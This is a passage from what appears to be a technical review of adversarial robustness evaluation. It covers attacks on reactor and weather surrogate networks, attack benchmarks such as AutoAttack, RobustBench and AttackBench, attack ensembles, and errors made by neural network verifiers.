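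The attack may replace up to k of the 102 inputs. It searches with differential evolution, which needs no derivatives. Each candidate in the population specifies which inputs to replace and with what values. Over 150 generations, the method combines candidates and keeps a new one if it changes the output more than the one it would replace. An attack succeeds if it changes the network's original prediction by more than 30%.

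To explain why the networks differed, Roy and colleagues define the effective perturbation dimension. With sᵢ as the length of column i of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly input i moves the whole output, it is:

d_eff = (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ²

The value is 1 if one input has all the influence and equals the number of inputs if all inputs have equal influence. For the two-input classifier, whose columns have lengths 2 and 1, it is 9/5 = 1.8. The table gives the measured values and the success rates on 310 test inputs.

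| Network | d_eff | One input replaced | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

The pattern mostly fits the definition. Where one input has nearly all the influence, single replacements succeed most often and further ones add little. Roy and colleagues add a second factor, the average column length, to explain why POD-DeepONet isn't the most vulnerable overall. Its average is only 0.0003, compared with about 0.002 for NOMAD and MIMONet. But this average is taken over 102 inputs, only one of which has a long column. Combining the published averages with d_eff gives a total sensitivity, √(Σsᵢ²), of between 0.03 and 0.04 for all four networks, so the low average adds little to d_eff. Roy and colleagues also argue, more convincingly,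 that POD-DeepONet builds its output from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far the output can be distorted.

The measure also ignores the direction in which each input moves the output. Two columns of length 1 give d_eff = 2 whether they point in the same direction, with a combined effect of 2, or in opposite directions, with a combined effect of zero.

Random replacements did far worse than differential evolution, succeeding on S-DeepONet only 1.0% of the time with three inputs. But each test input got only 50 random trials, while differential evolution could evaluate about 18,000 candidates. PGD also did worse than differential evolution on most of the networks, although it did better on NOMAD with ten inputs (82% against 66%). PGD took 100 steps of size 0.01. If that size is in standard deviations, PGD could move an input at most one standard deviation from its starting point. Differential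 evolution could jump across the whole allowed range at once.

### Are the reactor perturbations plausible?

Every replacement value lies within one standard deviation of the training average. Roy and colleagues argue that this keeps the inputs inside the range of the training data and hides them from anomaly detectors. The claim about the range holds for the inlet velocity (4.25 to 4.77 m/s) and temperature (275 to 309 K), because both intervals lie well inside the design limits.

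It fails for the heat flux. Each training profile is half a sine wave that falls to zero at both ends of the wall, with a peak between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m². The last three of the 100 values can therefore be at most about 1,300, but the allowed replacements start at 6,285. Attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on these positions. One altered point also breaks the sine shape, so a detector could catch it by fitting a sine wave to the profile. The published argument about detectors adds up the deviations of individual inputs as if they were independent, but a single number, the peak, determines all 100 flux values.

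The rule also limits the new value, not the size of the change. A flux near zero is two standard deviations below the average, so the attack can raise it by three standard deviations. This probably helps explain why S-DeepONet, which reads the profile in order and is most sensitive to its end, looked so vulnerable.

Single replacements raise a different problem, because much of the 30% change they cause on the other three networks may be correct. Every successful replacement there changed the inlet velocity or temperature and left the flux profile intact, so the perturbed input was an ordinary operating condition. For such inputs, the network's prediction is normally within about 1.5% of the solver's. If pressure losses grow with the square of the velocity, for example, an increase from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s raises them by 42%. All the outputs also passed a check for unusual values, as correct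 outputs would.

Roy and colleagues describe the result as a rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, but the first figure is the network's error relative to the solver, while the others measure how much the network's own output changes when its input is perturbed. In their scenario, where someone falsifies a sensor reading, a large output change does mean a wrong picture of the reactor, but an exact solver given the same reading might be similarly wrong.

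There is some indirect evidence of genuine network error. The single replacements that succeeded against S-DeepONet moved the other networks' output by more than 30% only 2% to 6% of the time, but four networks that all follow the solver closely should respond alike. The threshold exaggerates the disagreement, because changes of 29% and 31% count as opposite results, and about a fifth of these replacements altered the flux profile.

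### Steering a weather forecast

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, tried to make a forecast match a chosen false one. Their target was FourCastNet, a neural weather model that predicts 20 variables on a global grid. They had white-box access and used gradient descent to minimise:

‖F(x + δ) − t‖²

Here F(x + δ) is the 24-hour forecast and t is the target weather, taken from 120 hours after the starting time. This is a targeted counterpart to the fixed-answer error, since t stays the same throughout the search.

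With no limits on the perturbation, the 24-hour temperature forecast came closer to the target than to the true weather. Changing only the temperature two metres above the ground worked almost as well. When the perturbation was also confined to a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. The paper attributes this to the way the model mixes information between places. It presents these results as maps for a single starting time, without success rates.

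Their plausibility constraints limit the perturbation to chosen variables and a chosen region, and add penalties for extreme values and abrupt spatial changes. The penalty for extremes uses one global limit for each variable, its highest value in a five-day forecast, so it would not penalize desert heat in Antarctica. Changing only surface temperature also leaves pressure, wind and the air above unchanged, although these normally vary together. The attacker they describe falsifies sensor readings, but the experiment alters the finished starting state. Forecasters build that state by combining the readings with other observations and an earlier forecast, which could dilute or reject a false value.

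Arif and colleagues call the perturbations small because their total ℓ2 length was 0.565 times that of random noise for the temperature attack and 0.105 times for the patch. But the noise covered all 20 variables, while the attacks changed only one. Per changed value, the temperature attack was about 2.5 times as strong as the noise (0.76 standard deviations) and the patch about 2 times as strong (0.59 standard deviations). If the standard deviation is the usual one for surface temperature across the globe, around 20 °C, these are typical changes of 15 °C and 12 °C, which a meteorologist would notice.

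The comparison with noise is also weak because FourCastNet's reported resistance to noise concerns the average of many noisy forecasts, in which individual deviations partly cancel. Smooth perturbations may also persist where noise does not, as Winkler and Denhard found with Pangu-Weather. A physics-based model that started with such a large temperature change would probably retain much of it over the next 24 hours too. Without running one, we can't tell whether the experiment shows a fault in the network or the ordinary effect of a wrong starting state.

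### The cost of rerunning the solver

One objection to using the rerun error is that it requires running the solver, and people build these networks because the solver is slow. The table shows the time per attack step, in seconds, from Sun's measurements.

| Test | Fixed-answer error | Rerun, without solver derivative | Rerun, with solver derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow, 20 inputs | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
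| Burgers, 50 inputs | 0.009 | 0.167 | 0.630 |
| Navier–Stokes, 1 input | 0.42 | 1.94 | 7.20 |

Darcy flow takes little compute because it is a single steady problem. The other two solvers take thousands of small time steps, and the backward pass requires the intermediate states from all of them. This makes adversarial training impractical for Navier–Stokes, where 500 passes through 1,150 training inputs would take an estimated 446 days on one graphics processor. Testing is far more manageable, since a 50-step attack on a batch of six inputs took 12 minutes, or two minutes per input.

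Memory use is easier to reduce than running time. For Navier–Stokes, storing only some of the solver's states and recomputing the rest cut memory use from 20.7 to 5.3 gigabytes and made each step only 16% slower. Three-dimensional problems remain much harder because a 256³ grid has 256 times as many points as a 256² grid.

Many industrial solvers can't supply a derivative automatically. Some have an adjoint that computes the product J_Gᵀe, which is all the attack needs. For a solver without an adjoint, estimating the derivative by changing one input at a time would take 131,072 solver runs per attack step on a 256 × 256 grid.

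Searching with the network alone and rerunning the solver only on the final perturbation takes less computation. This identifies false alarms and would have greatly strengthened the reactor study, where rerunning 100 successful attacks would have added only about 6% to the 1,546 simulations already in the data set. But it doesn't ensure that the search finds harmful perturbations. The Burgers searches that ignored the solver's response ended at inputs where the network was slightly more accurate than before.

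Comparing two independently trained networks takes even less computation. If their outputs at the perturbed input differ by D, at least one of them is wrong by at least D/2, by the triangle inequality. A tester could search for disagreement using ordinary gradients, though this would miss any error the networks share. Sun suggests using coarser solvers or approximate adjoints to find candidate perturbations and the full solver to check them, but has not tested this.

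Weather forecasting has no exact solver to rerun on the perturbed input. A physics-based forecast is also an approximation, so a large difference between it and the network's forecast would show that the two models disagree. Only later observations of an unperturbed case could help decide which model to trust.

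## How close an attack comes to the true worst case

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. Running several attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each input gives a better estimate of robustness, but doesn't show how far off the estimate still is. On small networks, an exact verifier can often determine whether the network is robust.

### Why more attacks can only help

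Let d*(x) be the true distance from an input x to the nearest misclassified point, and let d₁(x), d₂(x), … be the distances that various attacks find, with a failed attack counting as infinite. Each of these is at least d*(x), so adding an attack either brings the smallest one closer to d*(x) or leaves it unchanged. At a fixed perturbation budget, an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so adding an attack either lowers the measured robust accuracy towards its true value or leaves it unchanged.

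Keeping the most harmful result from many attack attempts assumes that every attempt respects the budget and that the network always gives the same output for the same input. If a randomised network misclassifies an image on 1% of passes regardless of the perturbation, 500 tries will produce at least one error 99.3% of the time, which makes the network look much worse than it is.

A new attack helps only if it finds harmful perturbations for inputs that the other attacks missed. If 1,000 inputs have a harmful perturbation within the budget and the first attack finds one for 900 of them, a second attack can help only on the remaining 100.

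| Added attack | Successes alone | Successes among the 100 missed | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the same inputs as the first | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Fails independently of the first | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Weak, but works differently | 300 | 60 | 960 |

The weak attack adds 60 successes, while a much stronger attack with the same blind spots as the first adds none.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

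AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD, has become the standard test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and no target class;
2. Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for a minimal perturbation, also with nine targets;
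4. Square, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein point out that different attacks can give similar robust accuracies on a network but succeed on different inputs. The four attacks also have different weaknesses. Square, for instance, can still work when the gradient is masked. The tester has no settings to adjust, which makes results from different research groups easier to compare.

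AutoAttack stops attacking an input once one of its attacks succeeds, so it takes far more computation on robust networks. An input that withstands every attack takes the full 9,727 queries, while one that fails in the first attack takes about 200. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 7,566 queries per image on a network with 77.1% robust accuracy, close to the 0.771 × 9,727 ≈ 7,500 expected from the robust images alone. They measured an average of 195 on a network with 0% robust accuracy.

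*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. At publication it covered more than 120 models, with separate rankings for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 perturbations and common corruptions such as blur. A defence tuned against AutoAttack could score well without being robust, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence. They especially want these results when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

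*Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has an old copy of the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ perturbations. The leading network in that copy, from 2023, classified 93.27% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. The runner-up had a robust accuracy of 70.69%, or 38 fewer of the 10,000 test images. Newer networks have probably done better than both. The table lists the best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure because a later attack may have found more errors.

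### Scoring an attack against a pool

AutoAttack gives a number for the network but none for itself, so a high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or from a weak test. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to score the attacks instead. They run many attacks on the same network and record the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. These smallest distances define a robustness curve, and each attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to it:

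optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A)/(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean inputs, and ε₀ is the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the pool's curve. An attack that matches the best of the pool on every input scores 1, and one that finds no successful perturbation within ε₀ scores 0.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance to misclassification, counting distances above ε₀ as ε₀ and already misclassified inputs as zero. This makes the score easy to compute by hand. Suppose a network classifies four inputs correctly, and attacks A and B find errors at these distances.

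| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Input 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 4 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Optimality | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1 |

The pool's curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 1, then at 50% up to 3 and 25% up to 4, so the area under it is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. Attack A scores (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.25) = 0.86.

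The score compares an attack with the best results in the pool, not with the true optimum. Suppose the true minimal distances are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and someone adds an attack that finds them. Then ε₀ is 3 and A* is 1.625, and the scores of A and B both fall to 0.55, although neither attack has changed. The combination of A and B, which had scored a perfect 1, falls to 0.73.

A score can also be close to 1 when an attack greatly overestimates the distance on some inputs, because the most robust input determines ε₀. If the network had a fifth input on which both attacks found an error at a distance of 40, A would score 0.980 and B 0.987. Their order would reverse, and both would look nearly perfect, although A's distance on the second input would still be twice the best known distance.

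Cinà and colleagues tested each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with 2,000 queries per image. For attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. The best average scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% in ℓ0, 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞, each from a different attack. Targeted Auto-PGD scored highest in ℓ∞, where FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which means that even the best one in each norm missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found.

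Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the size of the step. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. This is consistent with the reasoning behind Auto-PGD, but the attacks differ in many other ways, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of either choice.

An attack may also score poorly because of how it was implemented. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. One difference was that the original used cross-entropy loss and the other used the difference-of-logits ratio.

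### Building an ensemble from the pool

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to choose a whole ensemble. They took 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, then built the ensembles on 17 of them and tested on the other 13. Each network classified 1,000 images.

Their pool contains seven minimal-perturbation attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. Besides a basic run, an attack can have runs aimed at each of the nine most probable wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. The pool's best distances form what they call the attack frontier. Running everything for 1,000 queries would take tens of thousands of queries per image, so they look for a smaller combination that comes close:

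1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For every run, consider raising its allocation to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Compute how much each change would raise the ensemble's average optimality on the 17 networks, and divide by the extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the queries run out or nothing improves the score.

This greedy method favors attacks that add the most to those already chosen. In the four-input example, suppose a third attack finds distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Alone it scores 0.86, the same as A and higher than B. But once A is in the ensemble, the third attack lowers only the fourth input's distance, from 6 to 4, which doesn't change the score because ε₀ is 4. Adding B instead raises the score from 0.86 to 1.

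The same thing happened with real attacks. In the ℓ2 norm, the attack with the highest score in AttackBench, Decoupled Direction and Norm, received no queries. About half of the 12,000 queries went to a primal-dual gradient attack that ranked fourth on AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks. The two studies used different networks, which may explain some of the mismatch, but a ranking of single attacks is still a poor guide to which ones to combine.

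Scionis and colleagues recorded ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the previous one. The table compares them with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The last two columns show the number of networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average optimality | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | As strong over the whole curve | As strong at the standard budget |
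|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

The ensembles did almost as well on the 13 test networks as on the 17 used to build them, with average scores never more than 0.4 points apart. But all 30 networks are published defences, most of them adversarially trained, so the ensembles could do worse against an unusual defence.

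The comparison over whole curves favours the new ensembles because they were built to maximise this score and the frontier comes from their own pool, which doesn't include AutoAttack. AutoAttack also doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. These lines lie above the true curve where it flattens towards zero, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. This could matter in ℓ∞, where the average scores differ by only a third of a percentage point.

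At the standard budgets, which suit AutoAttack better, the most convincing result is in ℓ2, where the 12,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 networks, but on five of those the difference was only one or two images out of 1,000. Neither method is always stronger, so a tester with enough computing time can run both and keep the better result for each image.

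### Does it save computation?

The ensemble with 4,000 queries can replace AutoAttack on robust networks while using fewer queries. AutoAttack needs around 6,700 per image on a network with 68% robust accuracy. The ensemble's ℓ∞ robust accuracy was at most 0.6 points above AutoAttack's on the eight CIFAR-10 test networks and up to 1.5 points above on the ImageNet networks.

On fragile networks, the ensemble of minimal-perturbation attacks saves no queries over AutoAttack at a single perturbation budget, because AutoAttack stops after its first success and may need only a few hundred queries. The ensemble has the advantage when the tester wants the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because its attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each input.

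Unlike AutoAttack, the ensembles contain no gradient-free attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the ensembles unsuitable for testing defences that mask the gradient. MALT has the same limitation.

A developer who wants to know if a new defence beats an established one may also need fewer queries. The developer first tests the new defence with 4,000 queries. If its curve is already below the established defence's curve at 12,000 queries, the developer can reject the new defence immediately, because more queries can only lower its curve further.

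This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust. More queries could also lower the established defence's curve, perhaps below the new defence's. To be certain, the developer would need a certificate showing that the established defence is as robust as its curve suggests.

### One budget or the whole curve

Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation an attack may use. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool network P on four inputs have sizes 1, 1, 5 and 5, while those for network Q all have size 3. Q is more robust at a budget of 2, where P can be fooled on two inputs and Q on none, but P is more robust at a budget of 4, where Q can be fooled on all four inputs and P still on only two.

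| Budget | Robust accuracy of P | Robust accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |

Scionis and colleagues found many such changes when they ranked the 30 networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places, and in the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. They therefore prefer to judge a defence by its whole curve.

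Changes in rank can exaggerate the instability, though. At very small budgets the order mostly reflects accuracy on clean images, and at very large ones nearly every network fails, so a few images can move a network several places. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks change places in ℓ∞ beyond the standard budget.

Their defence optimality index summarises each curve in one number. For every image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. These distances form a defence frontier, and a network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. In the example, the frontier's distances are 3, 3, 5 and 5, which average 4. The distances for P and Q both average 3, so both networks have an index of 75%.

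The index ranks some real networks differently than accuracy at a single budget does. One CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations had 58.9%. Over the whole ℓ2 curve, the second network scored slightly higher, 60.4% to 59.5%, because it was more robust at larger budgets.

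Rankings also depend on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in ℓ∞ was 13th of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Another network, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranked in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but was 16th in ℓ∞.

There are also good reasons to keep a fixed budget. If a safety engineer knows how large disturbances can get, they need the robust accuracy at that size, not at ten times that size. A fixed budget also allows comparisons with earlier results. And a large enough perturbation can change what an image shows, in which case a changed prediction is no longer an error.

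The index also still involves a choice of budget, although Scionis and colleagues suggest that it avoids one. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, and a single image on which one network is exceptionally robust can determine that point. P and Q have the same index, but a tester who cares about perturbations of size 2 should choose Q.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all of the images that AutoAttack produces with it. This is relevant to a system with a detector, but AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could look for perturbations that fool both it and the classifier. Ease of detection doesn't matter to a tester who is measuring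 distance to the class boundary.

The sensible choice is usually to report the curve and mark the budget that matters for the application.

### Attacks against exact verification

An exact verifier searches the whole set of allowed perturbations. It either finds one that causes an error or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time. On networks small enough to verify this way, a tester can count how many harmful perturbations an attack misses.

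Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* while looking for networks that rarely fail together. They wanted to combine five networks into one classifier, which works best when the members make different mistakes. For each pair, they asked whether a single perturbation could make both networks misclassify the same image.

They trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs and ten outputs. For each of the 45 pairs of networks on each dataset, they tested 200 images at six ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. This came to 108,000 searches, which they ran with the Marabou verifier and with three gradient attacks, their own extensions of FGSM and I-FGSM for fooling two networks at once.

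| Dataset | Found by verification | Found by the strongest attack | Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16,826 | 5,574 | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 33,152 | 22,129 | 67% |
| Total | 49,978 | 27,703 | 55% |

The strongest attack missed at least 45% of the cases where a harmful perturbation existed. The true share may be slightly higher because about 1% of the verifier's searches on MNIST pairs timed out.

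These misses also distorted the comparison between classifiers. Amir and colleagues scored each five-network classifier by how often pairs of its members avoided failing together. The strongest attack gave two MNIST classifiers average scores of 83.1% and 92.5%. Verification gave 55% and 77%, so the attack overestimated both scores and put the difference between them at 9.4 points instead of 22.

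The study by Amir and colleagues shows that an iterated gradient attack can miss many errors even on tiny networks with ordinary training. The 45% figure is not an estimate of how many errors AutoAttack misses, because the study didn't use AutoAttack or any similar ensemble. A perturbation that fools two networks at once is also harder to find than one that fools either, because the networks' gradients can point in different directions. The misses were much more common on one dataset than the other.

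Verification soon becomes impractical as networks grow. When Amir and colleagues ran a verifier on two MNIST networks, with 60 ReLUs in total, a search usually took a few seconds. When they ran it on all five networks together, with 150 ReLUs, 35% of the searches hadn't finished after 24 hours.

Attacks and verifiers therefore work best together. A tester can run an attack first, then run the verifier only on the inputs where the attack failed.

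### Verifiers make mistakes too

Bugs in a verifier's software can make its proofs wrong, and these errors are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer for most test problems. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the annual verification competition take a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, they treat the network as robust.

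Troxell and colleagues instead built networks whose robustness follows from their design. One design uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same signal s with different constants added, and subtracts the smaller output from the larger:

max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5)

This difference is never negative. But suppose s can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and a verifier bounds each ReLU separately. The first output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the verifier's lower bound on the difference is −0.5. With many such pairs, the verifier needs a lot of extra computation to prove that the network is robust.

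They ran five leading verifiers on 225 problems, with a limit of ten minutes for each. The correct answer was always "robust".

| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexample | No answer in time | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

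Many of the eight false counterexamples came from numerical tolerances. Some arose when the budget was 99.9% of the exact distance to the boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer. A tester can catch most of these mistakes by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

They also don't cast much doubt on Amir and colleagues' result, even though that study used Marabou. Five errors on problems designed to be difficult can't plausibly account for a difference of more than 22,000 counterexamples.

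A false proof of robustness is more dangerous than a false counterexample, because it gives the tester no input to check. Troxell and colleagues found one in a separate test on networks they knew were not robust. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out every wrong class. The faulty verifier, which they don't name, checked the classes in turn but returned only the result for the last. If a perturbation could change the network's output from class 1 to class 2 but not to class 3, the verifier would report the network as robust. Its developers have since corrected the error.

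Some of the benchmark's answers are not proven either. For the 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a boundary point within the budget from 50 random starts and accepted the network as robust if they found none. Like any failed attack, a failed search does not prove that no such point exists, though no verifier reported a counterexample on these problems.

Another of their designs could help evaluate attacks. They used an optimisation solver to compute the exact ℓ∞ distance to the boundary for 31 small ReLU networks with 50 inputs and five classes. For each wrong class, the solver finds the smallest perturbation that raises its logit to that of the correct class, and the smallest of these perturbations gives the distance. Running attacks on the same networks would show how far each result is from the true minimum, rather than from the best result in a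 pool of attacks. The errors might well be different on large networks, but AttackBench could then use the true optimum in its score's denominator for at least some networks.
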